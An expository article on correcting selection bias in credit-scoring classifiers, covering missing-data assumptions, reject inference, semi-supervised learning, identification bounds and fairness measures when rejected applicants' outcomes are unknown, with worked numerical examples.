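# Using unlabelled data in training to correct selection bias in classifiers: reject inference and semi-supervised methods

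## Why the outcomes of rejected applicants are missing and why it matters

Credit scoring means predicting whether a loan applicant will repay, using what the lender knows about them. The lender fits a statistical model (a classifier) to its past loans, linking applicants' details to whether they defaulted, and then uses the model to decide on new applications. Applicants the lender rejected had no loan to repay or default on, so the training data contains no outcomes for them, even though the model will have to score similar people who apply in the future.

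Lenders often have no outcomes for most of their applicants. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. For the other 5,780, the bank has application details but no outcome. The missing share was larger at Lending Club, an American online lender, where only 223,102 of 1,839,397 applications in 2014 led to a loan, about one in eight. The lowest credit score among the funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applications had lower scores, so any prediction for those applicants from a model trained on the funded loans is an extrapolation.

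*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this situation its name. Labels, meaning recorded outcomes, are selective when they exist only for cases that received a particular decision. In bail decisions, a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists hiring among the affected fields. An employer sees the job performance of only the people it hires. Similarly, a payment company that blocks a suspicious transaction does not observe whether it was fraudulent. *SR-Fraud* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own estimates of how blocked payments would have turned out.

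The missing outcomes also prevent lenders from checking a model where it is more lenient than their own decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company whose loan officers decided every application. When a model predicted default on a loan that an officer had granted, the repayment record showed whether the model was right, but when the model favoured a loan that the officer had refused, there was no record to check. Lenders can therefore count their losses from bad loans, but nobody can count the losses from refusing people who would have repaid, which fall mostly on the applicants.

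### Three ways for outcomes to go missing

Let X be an applicant's recorded features, such as income and credit history. Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 if the applicant repays, or would repay if given the loan, and Y = 0 if the applicant defaults or would default. A is the lender's past decision, with A = 1 if it accepted the application and A = 0 if it rejected it. S is the applicant's group, such as sex or ethnicity, which the model may or may not use as a feature.

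The lender wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the share of all applicants with features X who would repay. Feelders (2003), in *An Overview of Model Based Reject Inference for Credit Scoring*, splits this into an accepted and a rejected part:

P(Y = 1 | X) = α · r₁ + (1 − α) · r₀

Here α is the share of applicants with features X whom the lender accepted, r₁ is the repayment rate among those accepted, and r₀ is the rate at which rejected applicants with the same features would have repaid.

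The lender's own files are enough to estimate α and r₁, but they contain nothing on r₀. Estimating r₀ requires an assumption about why the outcomes are missing. The usual classification of such assumptions goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976).

Outcomes are **missing completely at random (MCAR)** if acceptance has nothing to do with the applicant:

P(A = 1 | X, Y) = P(A = 1)

A lender that decided each application by coin toss would produce data of this kind, and its accepted applicants would be a representative sample of everyone who applied. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, set this case aside for ordinary lending, where lenders use a scorecard (the industry's word for a scoring model) to choose whom to accept.

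Outcomes are **missing at random (MAR)** if acceptance may depend on the recorded features but, given those, does not depend on the outcome:

P(A = 1 | X, Y) = P(A = 1 | X)

The name "missing at random" is a little misleading, since a rule that involves no chance also qualifies. In Feelders's example, a lender computes a score from X and rejects everyone below a cutoff. Once X is known, the lender's decision adds no information about repayment, so applicants with the same X would repay at the same rate whether accepted or rejected.

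Accepted and rejected applicants can still differ overall when the data are MAR. In a numerical illustration by Feelders, half of all applicants would repay. A single feature averages 6 among repayers and 2 among defaulters, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the lender accepts everyone above 3. About 86% of accepted applicants repay, yet the data are MAR. The practical problem with such a rule is that no one below 3 is accepted, so the model has to extrapolate to a region where there are no outcomes to test it against.

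Outcomes are **missing not at random (MNAR)** if acceptance still depends on the outcome after taking the recorded features into account:

P(A = 1 | X, Y) ≠ P(A = 1 | X)

Lenders can't see future outcomes, but their decisions can still depend on those outcomes, even given X, if they react to something that predicts repayment and is absent from X. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) gives the example of the County Court Judgment, a British court's ruling that a person owes a debt. Suppose staff turn down applicants who have one, even when their score is good. If the judgments are not in X, and people who have them default more often than X alone would predict, the outcomes are MNAR. If staff instead override the score because of a feature already in X, or something irrelevant to repayment, the outcomes are still MAR.

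Following the scorecard exactly doesn't guarantee this either, because the old scorecard may have used a feature that the new model lacks. Kozodoi and colleagues mention privacy rules and changes of data supplier as reasons a feature can disappear. The problem is nearly unavoidable with human loan officers, because they respond to unrecorded factors that D'Amour calls "intangibles".

Telling MAR from MNAR in a real data set is hard because the data lack the information that would settle it. Bücker calls the German bank's missing outcomes nonignorable by construction, which amounts to MNAR, because the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default. That reason is not sufficient under the definitions above. The bank used a scorecard with 13 characteristics, and if all 13 are on file and the staff followed the scorecard, the outcomes are MAR however strict the cutoff. An earlier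 analysis of the same data, which Bücker reproduces, estimated that acceptance was related to repayment even after accounting for those characteristics. But the estimate relies on months at the current address as a variable that predicts repayment and plays no part in acceptance, and Bücker finds that it hardly predicts repayment.

### Two hundred applicants in one score band

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 200 people in a single score band apply, and assume for now that they are identical in every recorded feature. The lender accepts 100, of whom 15 default. Of the 100 it rejects, 45 would have defaulted.

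| | Repay, or would have | Default, or would have | Total | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 85 | 15 | 100 | 15% |
| Rejected | 55 | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| All applicants | 140 | 60 | 200 | 30% |

The lender has data only for the top row. It therefore estimates the band's default rate at 15%, when the true rate is 30%. If it lent to everyone in the band, it would see twice as many defaults as it had planned for. Testing the model on accepted loans held out from training would not reveal the mistake, because those loans also default at 15%. Kozodoi and colleagues make the general point that testing on accepted cases overstates a scorecard's performance.

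The lender in this table must have used information that is related to repayment but missing from X. All 200 people have the same X, so a rule based on X alone could only accept everyone, reject everyone, or pick at random. Picking 100 at random would accept about 30 of the 60 defaulters and 70 of the 140 repayers. The lender accepted 15 of the defaulters (25%) and 85 of the repayers (61%), whereas MAR requires the two rates to be equal. Random picking would split the defaulters this unevenly less than once in 50,000 tries.

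Suppose the decisions depended on the court judgments, and the 100 rejected applicants were exactly those who had one. Adding the judgments to X would make the data MAR, because the recorded features would then account for every decision. But the lender would still have no observed outcomes for applicants with a judgment. It would know that its 15% applies to the half of the band without judgments, but the 45% would remain a guess.

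In real score bands, unlike this example, people with the same score can differ in their recorded features, and the lender may have chosen between them using details that the score doesn't capture. A model with access to all of X could then recover some or all of the difference. But no model can infer the second row from the first, because the observed outcomes would be the same whether 15 or 80 of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. The only other information on file is the rejected applicants' features, and what those can reveal is a theoretical question.

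### Selection bias and label bias

The mistake in the score band is an example of selection bias, where the training cases differ from the population the classifier has to score because of how those cases were selected. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) model this bias by assuming that only a person's group and true outcome affect whether the case stays in the data. Then the odds of a good outcome in the data equal the true odds multiplied by a constant specific to each group.

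In the score band, the odds of repayment are 85 to 15 among accepted applicants and 140 to 60 among all applicants, so selection has inflated the odds by a factor of about 2.4. This constant is the ratio of the repayers' acceptance rate (61%) to the defaulters' (25%). The assumption seems doubtful in lending, where acceptance depends heavily on X by design, so the factor will probably vary from one band to the next.

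Label bias is a different problem, in which the outcome is recorded but misstates the quantity of interest, and does so differently for different groups. Favier and colleagues cite a widely used American health-care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of the patient's need. Because less money had historically been spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, black patients were on average sicker than white patients at the same risk score. Their example of selection bias is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Its model's data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people were more willing to report neighbours of foreign nationality, which Favier and colleagues consider plausible, fraud by foreigners was over-represented in the data and fraud by Dutch nationals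 went unnoticed.

Selection bias and label bias can occur in the same data. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) describe a university that wants to admit students by potential. It sees grades only for the students it admitted (selection bias), and discrimination may push one group's grades below that group's potential (label bias). Methods that use rejected cases are meant to correct selection bias. They do not correct wrong labels, and a method that infers rejected cases' outcomes from those of accepted cases will tend to reproduce the label errors.

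### Fairness measures and groups with few accepted members

Whether selection bias treats groups unfairly depends on what counts as fair. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compare two measures that recur throughout this literature. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the new classifier accepts an applicant. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups:

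P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among the people who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1)

Hardt and colleagues argue against demographic parity because, if repayment rates really differ between groups, it rules out even a perfect classifier, one that accepts exactly the people who will repay. Rateike and colleagues assume that the true quantity, potential in their example, has the same distribution in every group, in which case the objection doesn't apply. Much of the disagreement is about whether this assumption is true.

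With selective labels, a lender can still check demographic parity for its whole applicant population, because that requires only decisions and group membership. Equal opportunity also requires the outcome Y for every applicant, including those the lender rejected, so checking it on accepted applicants alone measures a different quantity.

When few members of a group got loans in the past, the group suffers in several ways, most plainly because the lender has too little data to score its applicants accurately. Suppose a lender accepted 500 people from one group and 20 from another, and 20% of each group defaulted. The margin of error (two standard errors) is under 4 percentage points for the larger group but about 18 for the smaller, so the smaller group's true default rate could be anything from 2% to 38%. A model fitted to all 520 cases will mostly reflect what predicts repayment in the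 larger group. If something else predicts repayment in the smaller group, 20 cases will rarely be enough to reveal it, and good applicants will get poor scores. The lender then rejects them and never collects the outcomes that would have corrected the scores.

Banasik and Crook describe an extreme case in which a lender has rejected every unemployed applicant, so a model built on accepted applicants cannot use unemployment as a predictor. Equal acceptance rates across groups, known as demographic parity, would not necessarily help. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender can meet this standard by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, which can easily happen when training data for the second group are scarce.

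Selection can also make a group look more creditworthy than it is. If loan officers used to demand more of its members, the few they approved will have repaid unusually well, and a model trained on them may overrate the rest. The direction of the error therefore depends on how past decisions were made. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) analyses fairness corrections applied to data censored by such decisions, and finds conditions under which a group remains disadvantaged in the full population even after the correction.

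### Where a correction can enter

Researchers classify corrections for bias by the stage at which they act, as *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) explains. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some cases more weight or altering their labels. In-processing changes the learning method. Post-processing adjusts the finished model's output, typically by moving the score threshold for acceptance. Most of the research concerns the first two stages. Of the 341 publications in the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some counted more than once.

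Reject inference takes place before the model is finished. *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) uses the term narrowly, to mean inferring how rejected applicants would have turned out. Banasik and Crook use it for any attempt to correct a model in view of the rejected applicants' characteristics, which is the more useful sense here. Some methods change the data, either by guessing outcomes for rejected applicants and adding them to the training set or by giving extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected. Others change the training, for example by using a model that estimates acceptance and repayment jointly. Semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled cases together, can do either.

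Missing outcomes also affect, to some extent, the safeguards applied after training: adjusted thresholds, audits and human review. Hardt and colleagues' threshold adjustment needs only a person's score and group when it is in use. But setting the thresholds requires scores, groups and true outcomes for the same people, and the lender does not have outcomes for rejected applicants.

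## What theory says unlabelled cases can and cannot reveal

In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), the statisticians David Hand and William Henley concluded that the distribution of rejected applicants' features cannot improve a model of repayment unless the lender also assumes something about how features and outcomes are connected. Tom makes the same objection in *Reject Inference Fallacies* (2023), writing that the common practice of inferring rejected applicants' outcomes from a model built on approved ones "provides no new information". Much of the theory since 1993 is about which assumptions could supply the connection and how believable they are for loans.

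### Why features alone are not enough

Each rejected application gives the lender one more observation of X. With enough of them, the lender knows very accurately how common each combination of income, job and credit history is among applicants, which is P(X). But it needs P(Y | X), the chance that someone with those features repays.

Suppose one set of parameters, μ, governs P(X) and a separate set, θ, governs P(Y | X). Under MAR, and leaving out a factor for the lender's own decisions, the probability of everything on file is

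[product over all applicants of P(xᵢ | μ)] × [product over accepted applicants of P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)]

The repayment parameters θ appear only in the second bracket, which contains only accepted applicants. Adding more rejected applications would therefore change the first bracket but not the estimate of θ. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, trace a Bayesian version of this argument to Seeger (2000). They also describe a later result by Hansen, that a modeller can discard the unlabelled cases unless P(X) and P(Y | X) share a parameter. So a method that learns about repayment from rejected applicants' features must assume some such link between P(X) and P(Y | X), explicitly or implicitly.

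P(X) still matters in one respect, because a model's overall error is an average over applicants, and mistakes about common kinds of applicant raise it more than mistakes about rare ones. As Mey and Loog point out, unlabelled cases can therefore improve a classifier even when P(X) and P(Y | X) are unrelated. The lender can use them to see where accuracy is most needed, which helps if no available model fits well everywhere.

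### Missing at random: when accepted cases are enough

Under MAR, accepted and rejected applicants differ only in how common each value of X is, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift. In Feelders's illustration, a feature X averages 6 among repayers and 2 among defaulters, and the log-odds of repayment are exactly 4X − 16. Logistic regression fits a straight line to the log-odds, so it only has to estimate a slope and an intercept. The accepted applicants, those with X above 3, are enough to estimate both, so the fitted line is also correct for the rejected applicants.

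Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version. They assume that the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(Y | X). Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the parameters under which the observed outcomes are most probable. Applied to the labelled cases alone, it is minimax optimal: no other method has a better worst-case error by more than a constant factor. With n labelled cases, the excess error is roughly of order

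Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much a typical case reveals about the parameters. I_S is for the labelled cases and I_T is for the population the model will score. The trace (Tr) is large when applicants vary in ways that accepted applicants do not. For a line through the origin with a single feature, the trace is the average squared feature among all applicants divided by the same average among accepted applicants. If that ratio is 4, the lender can still extrapolate to all applicants, but it needs four times as many accepted loans as it would if it had accepted people at random.

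Kozodoi and colleagues also conclude that, in credit scoring under MAR, a logistic regression needs no bias correction. But this requires the model to have the right form, which is hard to know. Ge and colleagues argue that this is less and less of a concern because large modern models can represent almost any relationship. However, a model flexible enough to take any shape below the cutoff has parameters that data on accepted applicants can't determine, so I_S has no inverse and the guarantee no longer holds. A rigid model does extrapolate, but the lender can't check its form below the cutoff. Tom, however, holds that a model built on approved applicants already extrapolates quite well.

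Suppose the straight line is wrong, and the log-odds flatten out among low scorers. The best-fitting line then depends on where most of the cases lie, and a line fitted to accepted applicants will suit the high scorers best. Reweighting tries to correct this by giving each accepted applicant the weight

w(X) = P(X) / P(X | A = 1) = P(A = 1) / P(A = 1 | X)

If the lender accepts one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each accepted applicant of that kind is weighted to count as ten. Rejected cases help because the lender needs their features to estimate the acceptance probabilities. Ge and colleagues show that weighted maximum likelihood can be minimax optimal when the model is misspecified, provided the weights have an upper limit. When the model is correct, weighting uses the data less efficiently without any benefit.

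The limit on the weights is a serious restriction in lending. At the German bank, Bücker found that 63.4% of existing customers who applied were accepted, against 6.5% of new ones. One accepted applicant had an estimated acceptance probability of about 0.3% and so was weighted to represent 307 people. With weights this uneven, the 4,000 accepted loans gave about as much information as 342 equally weighted cases. Dropping the 3,872 new customers reduces the largest weight to 50, but the bank knows least about these customers. Weighting cannot correct for applicants whose acceptance probability is zero. Kozodoi and colleagues note that a reweighted training set still consists entirely of accepted clients. At Lending Club, some declined applicants scored below every funded loan, so no accepted case could be weighted to represent them.

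### What semi-supervised learning assumes

Semi-supervised learning avoids Hand and Henley's objection by assuming a link between P(X) and P(Y | X). Mey and Loog describe the usual assumptions. The smoothness assumption is that two cases close together in their features probably have the same outcome. The cluster assumption defines closeness by the clumps in the data, so that cases in the same clump share an outcome. Low-density separation is a variant in which the boundary between the classes runs through a region with few cases. The manifold assumption applies to data with many features that lie near a simpler surface. It requires outcomes to change gradually along that surface, because knowing the surface would not otherwise help.

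Generative models make the link explicit by describing how the features are distributed within each outcome class. In Feelders's example of such a model, half the applicants are defaulters, whose feature values follow a bell curve centred on 2, and half are repayers, whose values follow one centred on 6. A histogram of all applicants, without outcomes, therefore has two humps. Their positions determine the point where repayment and default are equally likely, which is 4. The lender would need only a handful of outcomes to know which hump is which. The two averages are parameters of both P(X) and P(Y | X), so the unlabelled cases here provide information about repayment.

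If the cluster assumption is true, a classifier's error can shrink exponentially with the number of labelled cases, compared with the usual rate of 1/√n. But if the two humps were salaried and self-employed applicants, who repay at similar rates, the method would find the same humps and draw a boundary unrelated to default.

The cluster assumption also looks implausible for loans. The 200 applicants in the band all have the same recorded features, yet 140 would repay and 60 would default, so no division of X into clusters could separate them. Low-density separation concerns the boundary where repayment and default are equally likely, but lenders usually set their cutoff at a default risk well below 50%.

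Standard theory also assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases are random draws from one distribution, which is false when labels are selective. If a cluster contains only rejected applicants, none of its members has a known outcome, so the cluster assumption can't be used to infer which outcome they share. There is also no general guarantee that using unlabelled data won't make a model worse. Mey and Loog report a result by Krijthe and Loog for a broad class of models that predict outcomes directly from features. Under mild conditions, there is always some possible set of true outcomes for the unlabelled cases on which the semi-supervised model performs worse than a model trained only on the labelled cases.

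### Which way loan default runs

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) show how to judge in advance whether P(X) and P(Y | X) are likely to be linked. They assume that the mechanism that turns causes into effects is independent of the distribution of the causes. If the features cause the outcome, P(Y | X) is the mechanism and P(X) is the distribution of the causes, so neither contains information about the other. Unlabelled cases are then useless for estimating P(Y | X).

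The argument changes if the outcome causes the features. When someone intends to write a 7, for example, the intended digit causes the image. The distribution of images is then a mixture of the distributions for each digit, and its shape contains some information about the classes. Schölkopf and colleagues extend this to "confounded" features, which share an unrecorded cause with the outcome, and unlabelled cases may help there too.

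For evidence, they sorted the data sets in published comparisons by causal direction and re-analysed the results. Across 26 classification data sets, self-training reduced errors in several of the anticausal or confounded ones but made no significant difference in the three causal ones. In regression, a semi-supervised method beat its ordinary counterpart on all seven data sets where the target caused some of the features (p = 0.016, the smallest value their test can give with seven data sets). It made no significant difference on nine causal data sets (p = 0.65). The results match their prediction, but the samples are small and the sorting relied on judgement.

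Default on a new loan happens after the application, so it cannot cause anything on the application form. *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) uses an example causal model of credit scoring in which age, education, job, income, savings and loan size all influence default, and default influences none of them. If the features and default were related only in this way, the features of rejected applicants would provide no information about P(Y | X).

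Even that model includes an unrecorded factor that affects both the size of the loan and default, and real credit files have many features that share a cause with default. A payment missed last year may do little to cause a missed payment next year, but both can result from an unstable income. Such features also tend to be good predictors. Of the 13 characteristics at the German bank, only the credit bureau's score passed Bücker's threshold for predicting repayment. Lending data therefore probably contain both causal and confounded features.

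The later paper *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) considers problems where some features are causes of the label and others are effects, such as risk factors and diagnostic tests for a disease. The useful information in these problems is the distribution of the effects given the causes. With no effects among the features, semi-supervised learning is again impossible. In *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) allow more complicated causal structures. They fit a generative model to each structure with the help of unlabelled data, then use it to produce synthetic labelled cases for training. To choose such a model, a lender would have to know roughly how its features relate causally to default. Even then, confounding only makes a link between P(X) and P(Y | X) possible. Applicants may not form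 clusters, or the clusters may not match repayment.

### Missing not at random: bounds and outside variables

Everything so far assumes MAR. If outcomes are MNAR, the lender cannot determine P(Y | X), even if it knows P(X) and the accepted applicants' repayment rate exactly. A quantity is partially identified when the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023). The lender can still work out which values are possible.

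In the band of 200 applicants, the lender accepted half (α = 0.5), and 85% of those repaid (r₁ = 0.85). The rejected applicants' repayment rate, r₀, is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1. The formula α · r₁ + (1 − α) · r₀ therefore puts the band's repayment rate between 42.5% and 92.5%, and its default rate between 7.5% and 57.5%. That is 15 known defaults and up to 100 more. The range includes both the true default rate of 30% and the misleading 15%. Its width equals the share of applicants rejected, however large the sample. For the German bank as a whole, the same calculation gives a default rate between 1.7% and 60.8%.

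*A First Course in Causal Inference* traces these bounds to William Cochran, who tried them in 1953 on surveys with missing answers and gave them up because they were so wide. Charles Manski revived them for causal questions in 1990. They are useful because they show how much of any narrower answer comes from assumptions.

If a lender assumes that the people it rejected were at least as risky as those it accepted, the lower end of the range rises to 15%. The lender could also limit how far it assumes selection departs from MAR. Bücker considers a limit under which a good applicant is at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same recorded features. This would cap the default rate in the score band at 22.5%, which is too low because the true ratio in that example is 2.4. The lender could not discover the mistake from its files. At the German bank, nine coefficients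 of the scorecard for existing customers were statistically significant in a model of accepted loans. Even under this fairly strict limit, the sign of only one of them was still certain after allowing for sampling error.

A lender can narrow the range of possible default rates with information from outside the application form. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses the fact that judges and loan officers differ in leniency. Suppose the lender randomly assigned 100 of the 200 applicants to each of two officers. The strict officer accepted 35, of whom 32 repaid, and the lenient officer accepted 65, of whom 53 repaid. Random assignment makes the two pools alike apart from chance differences, so a range that holds for one pool holds for the whole band. In the lenient officer's pool, 12 applicants defaulted and 35 were rejected, so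 their outcomes are unknown and the default rate is between 12% and 47%. The strict officer's pool gives a range of 3% to 68%, which doesn't narrow the estimate further.

Chen, Li and Mao also give conditions under which the rate can be calculated exactly. With two officers, their formula divides the difference in observed repayers by the difference in acceptances:

(53 − 32) / (65 − 35) = 21 / 30 = 70%

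This is the true repayment rate only because, in the example, the unrecorded factors that predict repayment are unrelated to how much the officers disagree about an applicant. That condition will usually fail if both officers reject the obviously bad risks and disagree only about middling ones. Chen, Li and Mao call the assumptions for exact identification overly strong, and derive bounds for when those assumptions do not hold.

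| Assumption about the 200 applicants | Default rate it allows |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% to 57.5% |
| Rejected applicants were at least as risky as accepted ones | 15% to 57.5% |
| As above, and repayers were at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted | 15% to 22.5% |
| Chance assigned applicants to the two officers | 12% to 47% |
| Missing at random | 15% |
| *True rate* | *30%* |

Another kind of outside information is a shadow variable, such as the months at the current address in the earlier analysis of the German bank. It must predict repayment but play no part in acceptance once the outcome and the other features are known. Bücker proves that a scorecard's own features are generally unsuitable. Any feature that changes the score also changes the chance of acceptance, and a feature is left out of the scorecard only if it doesn't help predict default. This fits the bank's data, where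 four of the 13 characteristics showed no clear influence on acceptance and none of the four came near the threshold for predicting repayment. With months at the address as the shadow variable, the odds of acceptance for a good applicant could be anywhere from 1.6 to 630,000 times those for a bad one with the same features.

A feature could still qualify if it affects repayment in a way the scorecard can't represent, for example if both very low and very high values are risky and the scorecard is linear. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) relaxes the other requirement by allowing proxies that don't predict the missing outcomes accurately. The method yields bounds rather than the exact figure a strong shadow variable would give. The proxy must still be unrelated to whether the outcome is missing, given the true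 outcome and the recorded features. A language model's rating of an application letter would not meet this condition if the letter had also swayed the loan officer.

The remaining option is to assume a distributional form. Heckman's selection model, for example, assumes that the unrecorded influences on acceptance and repayment are jointly normal. The results then depend on an assumption that the lender cannot check for rejected applicants.

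### Which fairness measures need the missing outcomes

A lender can check demographic parity without any outcomes, but measures that involve repayment differ in whose outcomes they require:

| What the lender compares across groups | Outcomes it needs |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rates (demographic parity) | None |
| Default rates among the people it accepted | Accepted applicants |
| Acceptance rates among people who would repay (equal opportunity) | All applicants |
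| Share of decisions that were correct | All applicants |
| Repayment rates of whole groups | All applicants |

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the equal-opportunity gap of a lender's own decisions is always zero when the lender calculates it on accepted applicants alone. Everyone in the sample was accepted, so the acceptance rate among good applicants is 100% in every group, however unfair the decisions were. Applying a new model to old accepted loans gives a gap that is not automatically zero, but it covers only people the old policy accepted.

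The obvious remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how prediction errors distort the result. For each group,

measured rate = true rate × (1 − r · ε / φ)

where r is the share of the group that was rejected, φ is the share that repays once the predictions have been filled in, and ε is the average prediction error among the rejected (positive if the predictions are too optimistic). In the score band, 140 people would repay and the lender accepted 85 of them, so the true rate is 61%. Suppose the lender assumes that the rejected would have repaid at the same 85% as the accepted. Then r = 0.5, ε = 0.30 and φ = 0.85, and the measured rate comes out at 50%.

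A second group could have identical records but rejected members who really would have repaid at 85%, which would make its true rate 50%. The lender would measure 50% for both groups and report no gap, when the true gap is 11 percentage points. Without any assumptions, the records are consistent with any rate from 46% to 100% for either group. Valdrighi and colleagues also derive conditions that guarantee a small true gap, but these depend on the prediction errors among rejected applicants. They estimate those errors by reweighting accepted cases, which again requires MAR and overlap.

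### What remains certain about the fairness-accuracy frontier

Lenders and regulators often want to know whether another rule could be at least as accurate for every group and at least as fair. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that the answer is sometimes yes whatever the missing outcomes are. They describe a rule by its error rate in each of two groups and the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. A rule is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other rule improves one of these three numbers without worsening another. Because they measure fairness by demographic parity, the missing outcomes affect only the two error rates.

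Their test fills in each missing outcome as a default if the existing rule rejects the applicant and as a repayment if it accepts them. These outcomes make the existing rule as hard to beat as possible. If a competing rule still makes fewer errors in both groups and has no larger an acceptance gap, it must be better whatever the true outcomes are.

Suppose a lender accepted 160 of the 200 applicants in a score band, 150 of them repaid, and a new rule would reject the whole band. Even if all 40 people with unknown outcomes would have defaulted, the new rule would make 150 mistakes, while accepting everyone would make 50. In the original band, 85 people repaid, 15 defaulted and 100 were rejected. If all 100 would have defaulted, rejecting everyone would make 85 mistakes and accepting everyone would make 115, so the data cannot show that rejecting this band is wrong. Within a single band, switching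 the decision is certain to reduce errors only if more than half of all applicants there have recorded outcomes that contradict the rule. That will rarely happen at a lender that funds one application in eight.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a single calculation on observed data that covers all applicants and accounts for the acceptance gap. If the result is zero, some set of missing outcomes would put the rule on the frontier, but if it is positive, none would. In the positive case, the calculation also produces a replacement rule, which uses applicants' features but not their group membership. The replacement lowers both groups' error rates by at least the calculated amount without widening the acceptance gap, and no other rule that is at least as fair can guarantee a larger reduction for both groups.

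The result counts a loan to a defaulter and the refusal of a good customer as equally bad, although the first usually costs the lender more. It also requires the lender to have some chance of observing both a repayment and a default for practically every combination of features, which excludes any part of the population where the lender accepted nobody. If outcomes are MAR and every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance, Liu and colleagues can locate the frontier exactly, and can do so for other measures of error and fairness. A lender with a hard cutoff has no chance of accepting the people below it, so neither result applies to them.

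## Reject inference by relabelling, reweighting and modelling the selection

Most established methods in credit scoring follow the same steps. The lender fits a model to its accepted applicants, assigns each rejected applicant a probability of default, q, and then fits a second model to all applicants. The methods differ mainly in how they choose q.

The equation that a logistic regression solves shows what the choice does. Let d = 1 if an applicant defaults and d = 0 if the applicant repays, so d is 1 − Y. Let p be the model's probability of default for someone with features x. Fitted to the accepted applicants by maximum likelihood, the coefficients solve

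[sum over accepted applicants of (dᵢ − pᵢ) · xᵢ] = 0

That is, the model's errors cancel out when weighted by each feature in turn. A rejected applicant enters the second model twice, as a default with weight q and as a repayment with weight 1 − q. Together the two copies add

q(1 − p)x − (1 − q)px = (q − p)x

A rejected applicant therefore changes the model only if q differs from what the model would have predicted anyway.

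### Labelling rejected applicants as good or bad

The simplest rule sets q = 1 for everyone the lender rejected. The second model learns to predict which applicants defaulted or were rejected, so it tends to repeat the old decisions. In the band of 200 applicants, the rule would count 15 real defaults and 100 assumed ones, giving a default rate of 57.5% when the true rate is 30%. Nguyen (2016), in *Reject inference in application scorecards*, cites a textbook view that the rule does little harm when a lender approves most applicants and is very confident in its rejections.

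*An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques* (Etimova, Gregory and Marcheva, 2013), a presentation from the credit bureau Experian, describes a milder version. The lender labels only the worst-scoring rejected applicants as bad, and sets the weights so that real defaults outnumber assigned ones by 70 to 30. Even this version changes few decisions, because it still copies the lender's old decisions.

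With a hard cutoff, the lender instead labels a rejected applicant bad if the first model's predicted risk is above a threshold, and good otherwise. If the threshold is 50%, someone with a 40% predicted risk of default is treated as certain to be good, so q = 0 and the applicant adds −0.4x to the equation. Someone with a 60% risk is treated as certain to be bad, so q = 1 and the applicant adds +0.4x. The second model will therefore tend to rate people below the threshold as safer than the first model did, and people above it as riskier.

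Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021), in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, identify this relabelling as a form of "classification EM", an algorithm that assigns each case its most likely label and refits. It does not recover the right coefficients even with unlimited data. In a simulation with 10,000 applicants and one feature, they hid the outcomes of everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was below 30%. A model fitted to the remaining applicants nearly matched one fitted to all 10,000, but relabelling then made the curve too steep.

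Few applicants have a predicted default risk above 50%, so this threshold labels nearly all rejected applicants good. In the score band, the first model predicts a 15% risk for everyone, so all 100 rejected applicants are labelled good and the estimated default rate falls to 7.5%. A 10% threshold would label all 100 bad and raise the estimate to 57.5%. Without further assumptions, these are the lowest and highest rates consistent with the records, so the estimate here depends entirely on the threshold.

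### Why fuzzy augmentation changes nothing

Fuzzy augmentation avoids the threshold by keeping the predicted probability as it is. A rejected applicant with a 40% risk enters the second model as 0.4 of a default and 0.6 of a repayment. At the first model's coefficients q equals p, so each rejected applicant adds

p(1 − p)x − (1 − p)px = 0

The accepted applicants' part of the equation is also zero at the old coefficients, because the first model was fitted by setting that part to zero, so the old coefficients solve the new equation too. Zeng and Zhao (2014), in *A Rule of Thumb for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, prove that no other solution exists, since the likelihood has at most one maximum. In the score band, the method adds 15 assumed defaults to the 15 real ones and gets 30 out of 200, the same 15% as before.

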